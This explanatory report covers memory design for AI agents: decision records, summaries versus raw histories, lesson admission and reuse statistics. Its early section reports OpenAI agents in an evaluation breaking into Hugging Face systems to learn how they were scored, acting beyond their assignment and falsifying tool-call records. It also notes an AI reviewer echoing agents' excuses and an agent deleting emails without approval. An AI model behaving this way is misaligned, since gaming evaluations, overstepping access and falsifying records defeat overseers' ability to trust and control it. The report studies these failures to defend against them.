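Written reasoning can be informative even when it leaves things out. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only its actions and outputs.

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have done the task without it. If the purchasing agent has to compare forty quotations in different currencies, its written calculation probably did produce the ranking. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. But a model can reject a supplier with an expired certificate in a single step, without writing anything down. The stated reason for the March decision is therefore less trustworthy than the calculation would be, although it is much easier to read.

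Unfortunately, models can do a growing set of tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates what recorded reasoning can add. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. It was unclear from the actions alone whether the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks or information about how the evaluation scored them. The reasoning pointed mainly to the scoring, which an automated analysis of 100 agents identified as the primary motive for around 60%.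 About 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised that they were acting outside their assignment.

METR didn't have time to check those classifications closely. It delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. One of the model's summaries didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description. An AI-written summary of an agent's reasons can therefore repeat the agent's own excuses.

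At least 96 transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though every case METR found was an obvious small test. Agents wanted to alter the record of their actions because they believed the scorer would read it, but they showed little interest in altering their reasoning. The reasoning may have been useful in this incident partly because the agents weren't writing it for a scorer.

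### Who can read the reasoning

Few people get as much access as METR did, and even METR could publish only thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning and had to paraphrase the rest. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Ordinary customers usually see less, such as the summaries that OpenAI provides for o3 and o4-mini. A developer can also return reasoning in encrypted form. An agent can send this back to the model but can't read it, and it isn't useful in a decision record. Access to reasoning differs between models and changes over time, so anyone designing a memory store should check the current documentation for their model.

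Future models may also do more of their reasoning without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly. Their main worry was that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But if the experts are right about the trend, memory systems will have to rely more on evidence from outside the model.

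### Ranking the evidence for a reason

The evidence in a decision record should be ranked by how fully someone else can check it, and each item should be labeled with its rank. The table shows this for the supplier case, with some invented details.

| Rank and label | Kind of evidence | In the supplier case | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed | Tool results and sources read | Registry entry giving 28 February as the expiry date, read at 09:15 | Whether the saved copy matches the registry's history |
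| 2. In force | Rules and versions that applied at the time | Purchasing policy, version 7 | Whether version 7 applied on 11 March |
| 3. Stated before | Reasons written before acting | "Certificate expired and policy requires one, so reject", written at 09:19 | When the agent wrote it, and whether the facts were right |
| 4. Stated after | Reasons written afterwards | An explanation added on 28 March | Whether the agent had read the supporting sources by 09:21 |

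The system can build this record in the following order:

1. Save each tool result as it arrives, with the time, in a log that the agent can't edit. The falsified records in METR's investigation show why the log needs this protection.
2. Add the rules that applied, with their version numbers.
3. Ask the agent for a short reason before it acts. Note whether the saved text is raw reasoning, a summary or part of the answer.
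4. Label any later explanation "stated after", and note which results the agent already knew when it wrote it.
5. If a stated reason conflicts with a tool result or a rule, keep both but don't let later work use the reason as a premise. If a reason cites a source that isn't in the log, mark it as unsupported.

Even when the ranking identifies a reason as an observed fact, that fact may not be why the agent made its decision. For a decision with large consequences, the system can test the stated reason by rerunning the decision several times with a valid certificate in the file and everything else unchanged. If the agent still rejects the supplier in most runs, something else was probably enough to cause the rejection. The system can then remove the delivery reviews and see whether the answer changes.

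Most decisions won't justify that much work, but adding labels takes little effort. In the March record, "Delivery reviews: opened" gets the label "observed". If the agent added the words "not relied on" after it sent the rejection, they get the label "stated after", and no later agent should treat them as established fact.

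## Keeping full histories, summaries or general rules

Even a carefully labeled record of the March decision omits most of the session that produced it. A developer could instead keep the full history, including the delivery reviews and every unsuccessful search. A summary might read "11 March: rejected for the parts order because the safety certificate had expired; ordered from a second supplier at a price 8% higher." Or the agent could draw a general rule from the case, such as "check the certificate before asking for a quotation", without keeping the supplier's name.

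The trajectory keeps everything the software recorded, but the agent has to reread it all, including outdated prices and dates. The summary is much quicker to read but may leave out something that matters later. The rule can help with suppliers the agent has never dealt with, but it omits the case it came from. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a good abstraction removes incidental names and actions but keeps the assumptions that made the lesson true. In the March case, the certificate policy is one such assumption.

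### Raw histories against five memory systems

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared raw histories with condensed ones in software development. It paired 344 programming tasks (the base tasks) from 12 Python projects with 2,987 earlier tasks from the same projects. A language model labeled how much each earlier task would help with its base task, and engineers checked the labels. About 20% of the earlier tasks were strongly related (for example, because they had the same underlying cause), 20% were weakly related and 60% unrelated. The researchers removed earlier tasks that gave away the answer. With open web access, the agent often found the published fixes and solved 93% of the base tasks without any memory, so the researchers blocked it from looking up solutions, which lowered the rate to 73%.

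To limit costs, Chen and colleagues ran the main comparison on 183 of the 344 tasks. In three trial runs without memory, the agent had failed 133 of these at least twice and solved the other 50 at least twice. Before each base task, the agent worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system built its store. They then froze the store and ran the base task three times. They did this with three kinds of history: related tasks only, related and unrelated tasks mixed, and a longer history of up to 35 tasks from the same project. In the raw condition, they put every earlier trajectory into the context window in full.

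They report two measures besides the success rate. Rescue captures cases where the agent fails without memory and succeeds with it, and Harm captures the reverse. If the agent solves task i in kᵢ of three runs without memory and in mᵢ of three runs with it, then over N tasks

Rescue = (1/9N) Σ (3 − kᵢ) mᵢ

Harm = (1/9N) Σ kᵢ (3 − mᵢ)

Rescue minus Harm equals the change in the success rate. Both numbers also include chance differences between runs, so neither isolates the effect of memory. If the agent solves a task in one of three runs with memory and one of three without, that task adds 2/9 to both Rescue and Harm, even though memory made no difference.

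The table gives the results for the 133 harder tasks with the longer project history.

| Condition | Solved | Rescue | Harm | Input tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.3% | – | – | about 6 million | 185 |
| Raw trajectories | 39.6% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 32.9 million | 113 |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 6.5 million | 184 |
| Mem0 | about 41% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 5.9 million | 166 |
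| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 6.7 million | 189 |
| Supermemory | 39.3% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 6.2 million | 183 |
| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 6.2 million | 181 |

The agent solved slightly more tasks with Claude-Mem than with raw trajectories, but the gap of three percentage points is about four tasks. Raw trajectories had a much clearer effect on effort, cutting steps by about 34% and output tokens by 28% compared with no memory, across all 183 tasks and the three kinds of history. The agent saved most of those steps while editing, and it also made fewer searches and opened fewer files. Chen and colleagues think it reused details that the memory systems had dropped, such as failed attempts and the order in which the earlier agent had inspected the code.

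Those savings required several times as much input. On the 50 easier tasks, input rose from 3.1 million tokens without memory to 23 million with the longer raw history. These figures exclude the input used to build the memories, so they somewhat understate the total for the condensed systems.

Memory was less useful when the agent could already do the work. The agent solved 94% of the easier tasks without memory, 90% with the longer raw history, and an average of 93.3% with the five memory systems. Unrelated history mainly added mistakes. Mixing it in on the harder tasks raised the five systems' average Harm from 7.1% to 8.0% and barely changed their average Rescue (11.7% to 11.5%).

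To see how memory causes failures, Chen and colleagues read failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They found 115 failures in which a memory visibly shaped the bad decision and sorted them into four types, though a failure could belong to more than one. The purchasing examples below are invented.

| Type | What the agent does | In purchasing |
|---|---|---|
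| Compatibility mismatch | Uses a memory whose assumptions don't fit the task | Demands a safety certificate for parts that don't need one |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | Checks the distributor's certificate when the manufacturer's matters |
| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | Cancels every open order when asked to replace one |
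| Failure to revise | Keeps following the memory despite contrary evidence | Sees the renewed certificate and rejects the supplier anyway |

Misapplied transfer was the most common type of failure with every kind of history, and it often happened after the agent had found the right file. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks. A closely related case can still rest on different assumptions, so choosing relevant memories doesn't solve the problem.

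All of these results come from one agent, Claude Code, running one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues also tested 29 more memory systems on 150 of the tasks, with related history only. Scores ranged from 46% to 52.7%, and 22 of the 29 systems beat the 47.8% scored with no memory. A simple text-search baseline scored 50%, better than 14 of the others. Each system had only one run, so small differences in score mean little, but elaborate memory systems don't seem to have a large advantage here.

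### What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

Chen and colleagues froze each memory store before testing it. In ordinary use, an agent keeps revising its notes, which can spoil good ones.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems, that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They showed the model the puzzles with correct solutions, one at a time, and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used those lessons. When it wrote lessons from the whole set at once, it stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. (The abstract has GPT-5.4 failing on 54% of the puzzles, but the results show it solving about that share.)

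A larger version used 33 puzzles and ten complete runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. Most of the drop therefore came from repeating the updates. Bad evidence can't explain the drop, because the model had correct solutions throughout.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways an update can introduce errors. The model may drop something important when it first condenses a case. Its existing lessons, including mistaken ones, may influence how it interprets the next case. And when it edits an old entry, it may remove a condition it no longer has any record of. If the supplier note lost its mention of the certificate this way, merging it with a note about another company's late deliveries could produce the rule "avoid small suppliers".

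Zhang and colleagues tested how much each step mattered by changing what the model could do during an update and comparing accuracy after 400 steps. Ordinary rewriting scored 43.2%. Adding new lessons without editing old ones scored 50%. Also hiding the old lessons from the model while it wrote new ones raised this to 70%, and keeping the raw trajectories instead of lessons scored 76.6%. Stopping the edits gained about 7 points, while hiding the old lessons gained another 20, so these numbers don't clearly support the researchers' claim that editing in place is the most damaging single step.

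Some of the damage comes from individual entries. In a simulated online shop, the last of eight procedures in one memory was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". When the researchers deleted that procedure, GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. They ran this comparison only once. In a science simulation, one stored lesson was that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary to change a substance's state, which is bad advice if the task is to freeze something.

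Better models don't avoid the problem entirely. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own memories, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but finished at 48%, above its 40% without memory. Choosing the peak afterwards exaggerates the decline, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below their scores without memory.

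Keeping raw trajectories was usually a strong alternative to writing lessons from them. On simulated household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the trajectories in context, and between 58% and 85% with written lessons, depending on the kind. Lessons worked better in a few settings, including for two of the four models on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Zhang and colleagues also accept that keeping raw trajectories can't work in the long term, because they grow without limit.

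### How a deleted lesson can come back

One response to a faulty lesson is to find it and delete it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that this may not be enough. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to reject any supplier whose certificate has ever lapsed, and it turns down five suppliers for that reason. Someone then deletes the rule. The five rejections are still in the history, so an agent that looks for patterns there may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and describe it as a chain:

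faulty lesson → trajectory → retrieved records → new faulty lesson

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks, then uses them directly, extracts action patterns from past successes, turns past successes into a higher-level plan, or analyses past failures to work out what to avoid. Any guidance it writes applies only to the current task, and the system discards it afterwards.

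To choose among the four, the system looks at how well each worked on similar tasks, giving more weight to closer matches and recent attempts. It scores an attempt as

r = clip(y − λκ, −1, 1)

where y is the outcome, κ is the number of extra model calls spent writing guidance, and λ is the penalty for each call (0.05 by default). "Clip" keeps the score between −1 and 1. The system also gives a bonus to options it has tried less often on similar tasks, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

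Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on household chores, online shopping and science experiments, over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. It averaged 59.9% success on separate test tasks, compared with 53.5% for storing trajectories alone, 49% for storing lessons alone and 49.3% for storing both. It had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

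That comparison doesn't show that discarding the lessons caused the gain, because Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its records. A more informative test had the agent write guidance as usual, then compared discarding it with saving it for later tasks. In all four settings tested, the agent succeeded more often when the system discarded the guidance. With Llama-4-Scout on the household chores, the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with saving. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on those chores, the rates were much closer, at 96% and 92.7%.

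Rebuilding guidance added few model calls in these tests, partly because the agent sometimes used records directly or finished sooner. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task and trajectory memory about 9.5. Wang and colleagues counted calls rather than tokens, so the actual costs could differ more.

The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker than the evidence for the design. In most of the six settings examined, lessons derived from apparently harmful ones were more likely to look harmful too. But "harmful" here means only that agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved the lesson, which could happen because those tasks were harder. Wang and colleagues say that this is an association. Anti-Persistence doesn't fully stop errors from being passed on, because temporary guidance still shapes the trajectories that the system keeps.

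Discarding everything also loses good lessons. On 30 AppWorld tasks, correct rules supplied by the researchers raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. Screening lessons before storing them might therefore help. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons, success for the lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46% on the shopping tasks. However, adding a fixed set of screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

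### Whether ReasoningBank contradicts these results

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *ReasoningBank*. After each task, their system uses a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded, then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation that may include the reasons for a decision. When the agent starts a new task, it retrieves the entries from the most similar past tasks.

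On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this approach beat both an agent without memory and a system that stored raw trajectories, with all three models tested.

| Model | No memory | Raw trajectories | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict. ReasoningBank adds new entries without rewriting old ones, so it avoids the repeated editing that Zhang and colleagues studied. It also handles tasks in a single stream, whereas Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of updates, which gave errors more time to spread. Anti-Persistence produces much the same kind of guidance from successes and failures, but differs from ReasoningBank on whether to keep it.

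Studies disagree on whether stored lessons work better than raw trajectories. ReasoningBank's lessons scored 4 to 7 points higher than trajectories, but trajectories scored 4.5 points higher on average in Wang and colleagues' tests and did better in most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Records of web browsing are long and full of irrelevant page content, so condensing them removes more noise. *S3Gym* (2026), which compares summaries with direct histories in games, also gives mixed results. Summaries did better on average in three games, including Tetris, but some kept a sensible goal and left out the details needed to carry it out. Neither of the 2026 papers with results favouring trajectories tests ReasoningBank, so the disagreement is unresolved.

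### Reasoning and rules that disappear during a task

An agent may face the same choice before it has finished its first task, because a long session can outgrow the context window. The software then usually has the model summarise its work, removes the older history and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, anything the compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

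Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they keep between tool calls. In OpenAI's documented example, the system drops the reasoning after each step. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that Anthropic's API lets developers clear old tool results and old reasoning separately. In their experiments with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, they kept earlier reasoning in the history until the context reached a set limit.

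They then tested what happens if the software deletes that reasoning just before the model writes its summary. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse without the reasoning. The test covered only three papers, with two runs of each. Because the software deleted the reasoning only before the summary, the test also doesn't show what happens if the reasoning disappears after every tool call. Still, a developer who finds that one model can do without its old reasoning shouldn't assume that another can.

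Summaries can leave out the reasons for an agent's decisions, even when the writer has access to them, because the instructions may not require them. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) requires the summary to cover progress, "key decisions made", constraints, useful data and next steps, but not the reasons for those decisions. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) similarly criticizes prose summaries for erasing the provenance an agent would need to revisit its reasoning.

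A summary can also add unsupported material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries doesn't come from anything the tools returned. After compaction, the agent can't tell a plan the summariser made up from a fact established by the environment. The paper proposes removing unsupported entries from the summary before the agent continues.

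Rules are especially easy to lose in summaries. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild existing software under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped about one of the three on average, and that about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summarizing dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

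These losses barely showed up in the task scores. For the two models with the largest context windows and enough compactions to judge, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference. The agents could reopen the files containing their work, but a rule stated only in the conversation had no other copy. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary omits the user's constraint on an email clean-up, and the agent deletes ten emails without approval. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

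The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research task in which summarizing at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified. Compacting after the agent finishes a subtask would be safer.

### Choosing what to keep

A developer can keep a full trajectory on disk and put only a summary in the agent's context window. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) recommends this arrangement. Its method summarizes a past trajectory for the current task, including which values have changed and what still needs checking. This raised success to 62.3% and used 48.9% fewer tokens during the task than supplying the full trajectory.

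| What the agent reads | When to choose it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | The new task closely resembles one old task, and the exact steps matter | High input costs, and old values that look current |
| Summary | The agent needs to know what happened but not how | Missing reasons, conditions and failed attempts |
| General rule | Several separate cases support the same lesson | Lost exceptions, and use on cases that only look similar |
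| Summary with a link to its source | The decision may need review, or details may matter later | An agent that never opens the link |

For most decisions worth remembering, the best default is a summary with a link to its source. A link alone isn't enough, so the summary should also specify when the agent needs to open the source, for example before it repeats a rejection or relies on a price. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included its location in the summary, results didn't improve for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

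The experiments on rewriting also suggest some rules for maintenance:

1. Keep the original trajectory for as long as any summary or rule depends on it, subject to limits on sensitive data.
2. When a summary needs updating, write a new one from the trajectory instead of editing the old summary.
3. Write a general rule only after comparing several cases, and list those cases and any exceptions beside it.
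4. Store users' restrictions word for word, outside the summary, and put them back into the context window after every compaction.

In the supplier example, the agent could keep the March log on disk and load this summary in June: "This supplier was rejected for the 11 March parts order because its safety certificate had expired on 28 February and policy required a valid one. Before applying this rejection to another order, check the registry for a renewed certificate. The March log lists the alternatives considered."

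## Deciding what should change future reasoning

In its daily work, a purchasing agent encounters supplier rejections, corrections from people, tool errors, and early or late deliveries. Any of these becomes a learning event when the agent or a person proposes it as a reason to behave differently later. Admission is the decision to add a learning event to the memory store and let it influence later work. This is hard because a single event rarely shows how much should change.

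### One correction and several possible rules

In an invented example, an agent orders brackets from the cheapest supplier. The purchasing manager cancels the order and writes, "Use the second supplier." The manager may know that the cheap brackets fail inspection, which would be a lasting reason to avoid them. The workshop may need the brackets by Friday, which would make this a one-time exception. The manager may also be annoyed about an unrelated late delivery, or may have misread the quotation. If the second supplier then delivers on time, that is only weak support for the correction, because one punctual delivery could be luck.

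Even if the correction was sound, it fits rules of very different breadth.

| Rule the agent could store | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Use the second supplier for this order | Nothing after today |
| Use the second supplier for brackets | Every bracket order |
| Use the second supplier whenever it sells the part | Most orders |
| Don't choose a supplier on price alone | Every choice of supplier |

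The agent can't choose between these rules by rereading the correction, but later events may help. For example, if the manager approves an order for bolts from the cheapest supplier a week later, the third rule is probably wrong. Asking "Is this for all bracket orders?" would be quicker, though an agent that asks after every correction soon becomes a nuisance.

A stored rule that is too narrow forces the manager to repeat the correction, while one that is too broad changes decisions the manager never considered, possibly without anyone noticing. For example, *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a note about deleting a scratch file that later led an agent to remove an access control. It is therefore usually better to start with a narrow rule. A broad rule is safer for prohibitions where a violation would have severe consequences, such as a ban on buying from a company under sanctions.

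*TellOnce* (2026), a system for correcting coding agents, uses the wording of a correction to decide the clearest cases. For example, "be detailed this time" changes the current task but not the stored preference. If a correction seems meant to last, the system compares it with the user's original words and the existing rules, then stores it with its scope, conditions, exceptions and supporting feedback. This works well when people make the scope explicit, but the wording of "Use the second supplier" doesn't show whether it applies once or every time.

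Memory software can store a preference the user never expressed. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion about buying audiobooks, and the user changed the subject by asking when their passport expired. The memory software LangMem still stored the suggestion as the user's preference. All four agents tested then followed the suggestion at the next audiobook purchase without asking for confirmation.

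Two other proposals make admission to memory an explicit step. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each candidate memory on future usefulness, factual confidence, novelty, recency and type of content, and finds that type of content matters most. It does not score the authority of the person or system that supplied the information. *AdaMem* (2026) lets users describe in ordinary language what they want remembered, then revises those policies based on their feedback. Its average accuracy on questions about past conversations was 84.35%, compared with 80% for Mem0, a common memory system, and it stored about 9% less. The paper also reports a gap between learning a policy and following it, so a system with a sensible admission rule may still store the wrong things.

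### What happens when an agent stores everything

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how adding and deleting memories affects agents over long runs. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | What it does | Test tasks | Records at the start | Past cases retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
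| AgentDriver | Predicts a path for a self-driving car | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies network attacks from traffic data | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

The study compared four policies for adding records. The first added nothing to the starting records, and the second stored every finished task. The third, coarse selection, stored a result if a language model judged it good enough. For EHRAgent, the model only had to signal that the task was complete. The fourth, strict selection, simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each result with the correct answer.

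They also tested three policies for deleting records. Periodic deletion removed records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved during a recent period. History-based deletion removed a record after several uses if the work that drew on it was poor on average:

(1/n) Σ Φ(qₘ, eₘ) ≤ β

Here n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, Φ scores the result eₘ of each task qₘ that used the record, and β is a threshold. Combined deletion used both tests. Its printed formula would delete a record only if it failed both tests, but the written description and the small resulting stores suggest that failing either was enough.

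The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in parentheses.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse selection, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Coarse, periodic deletion | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
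| Coarse, history-based deletion | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse, combined deletion | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Strict selection, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict, periodic deletion | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, history-based deletion | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, combined deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

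Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, although only slightly for CIC-IoT Agent. Strict selection beat both. Coarse selection helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver scored lower with it than with its original 180 records alone.

Xiong and colleagues report that combining selective addition with deletion gained about 10 percentage points on average over storing everything, but results varied widely. With strict selection and combined deletion, the three agents gained about 30, 17 and 3.5 points. With coarse selection, the first two gained 16 and 3 points, and the third, CIC-IoT Agent, lost 6. The strict results are also an optimistic estimate of what human review would achieve, because the simulated reviewer always had the correct answer.

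One proposed explanation for these results is experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. As the stores filled up, task similarity and output similarity rose together. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A second test is more convincing. For AgentDriver, the researchers retrieved the same past cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better with the corrected outputs than with its own. The gap grew during the run under the add-everything and coarse policies but shrank under strict selection, where the agent did slightly better with its own outputs after about 2,000 tasks. Errors in memory therefore lead to errors in later work, which agents can store in turn. The researchers call this error propagation.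 A purchasing agent that once misreads a price per hundred as a price per item could repeat the mistake on every similar order.

A stored case can also mislead without containing an error. The records that history-based deletion removed and those it kept came from tasks that looked about equally similar to the new ones, but the removed records' outputs were much less like what the agent went on to produce. The researchers call this misaligned experience replay. Low output similarity could also mean that the agent correctly ignored a record, but removing these records raised scores by 1 to 4 points under strict evaluation, so at least some of them were unhelpful.

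With the coarse evaluator, history-based deletion lowered AgentDriver's score by 3 points and CIC-IoT Agent's by almost 8. An unreliable evaluator admits bad records and later deletes good ones. If a developer can't judge results reliably, periodic deletion is safer. It shrank the memory stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered a score by more than 2 points.

### How many successes justify reuse

History-based deletion waits for several uses before it judges a record. How many uses are enough depends on what a mistake would cost.

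In another invented example, the purchasing agent has a saved procedure for completing a customs form. Each correct reuse saves five minutes, and each error delays a shipment and takes up 600 minutes of staff time. The procedure has worked three times and never failed.

The usual way to estimate its success rate starts from a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely before there is any evidence. After s successes and f failures, the distribution becomes

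Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

Three successes and no failures give a mean of 4/5, or 0.80. With no failures, the one-sided 95% lower bound is

L = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which gives about 0.47. So, given the uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the true success rate is above 0.47. Twenty successes raise the mean to 0.95 and the lower bound to 0.87.

If p is the probability that the procedure works, reuse saves time on average only when

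5p − 600(1 − p) > 0

so p must exceed 600/605, or about 0.992. At a probability of 0.80, each reuse loses 116 minutes on average. Even after twenty successes, it loses about 22 minutes. The mean passes the threshold only after 120 successes in a row, and the lower bound only after 360.

The mean is the right number for average time saved. The lower bound is a sensible extra precaution when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A uniform prior is pessimistic for a procedure copied from official guidance, so a better-informed prior would require fewer successes.

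If the agent can check the form, reuse is worthwhile at a much lower p. Suppose a one-minute check catches every error before the form goes out. Reuse then saves four minutes when the procedure works and loses one when it doesn't, so it saves time on average whenever p is above 0.2. For most high-stakes decisions, adding a check is more practical than waiting for hundreds of successes.

These counts are also reliable only if someone would notice a failure. If customs takes two months to report errors, three apparent successes may be forms that nobody has examined yet.

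Finally, the counts apply only to the kind of situation that produced them. Twenty correct forms for steel brackets provide little evidence about a form for batteries, which may fall under different rules. The formula assumes that every use has the same chance of success, and a new kind of goods breaks that assumption. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant, but for batteries the agent should start again from something close to the prior instead of carrying over all twenty successes.

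### Making the estimate depend on the task

In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by estimating how useful a memory is for a particular task. Their example is depth-first search, a strategy that follows each path to its end before trying the next. It works on small programming problems but fails on large ones with strict limits on computer memory. They also object to raw success rates, because a memory that worked the only time it was used shouldn't outrank one that worked 97 times out of 100. The Beta formula already corrects for this, giving the first memory a mean of 0.67 and the second 0.96.

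Their system, BEAM, works as follows:

1. After a task, it compares several attempts and writes a lesson with a title, a one-line description and a reusable principle.
2. For a new task, it retrieves six lessons by similarity.
3. A small language model reads the new task x together with each lesson m and produces the two parameters of a Beta distribution: (α, β) = 1 + softplus(g(x, m)). Here g is the model's raw output, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. If the model finds little evidence either way, the result stays close to Beta(1, 1).
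4. The system draws a random value from each distribution, combines it with the lesson's similarity score, and keeps up to three lessons. The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, gives uncertain lessons an occasional chance.
5. It condenses the chosen lessons into advice for the current task, and the agent attempts the task with both.
6. To find out which lessons helped, it repeats the task with each one left out in turn. The contribution of lesson i is Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ, where R is 1 if the agent succeeded with all the lessons and 0 if it failed, and R₋ᵢ is the result without lesson i.
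7. It turns these results into a target score for each lesson, then trains the small model to predict scores closer to the targets.

The target is

yᵢ = λ(1 + Aᵢ)/2 + (1 − λ)(R + R̄ᵢ)/2

where R̄ᵢ is the average result of the repeats that kept lesson i, and λ sets the balance between the lesson's own contribution and the general success of the sets that included it. Suppose the agent succeeds with three lessons, fails without the first, and still succeeds without the second or the third. The first lesson gets a target of 1. With λ at 0.5, the other two get 0.625, because they were present for some successes but made no difference themselves.

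Step 7 differs from the textbook update, which would simply add 1 to α after a success. The small model instead learns to reduce

(yᵢ − μᵢ)² + λ_var σᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of its predicted distribution, and λ_var sets the weight on the variance. Two further terms help it rank lessons correctly and discourage unsupported confidence. This training lets the system judge a lesson on a task it has never seen, which counting can't do. The drawback is that α and β are no longer counts, so nothing guarantees that a lesson used 100 times gets a more certain estimate than one used once.

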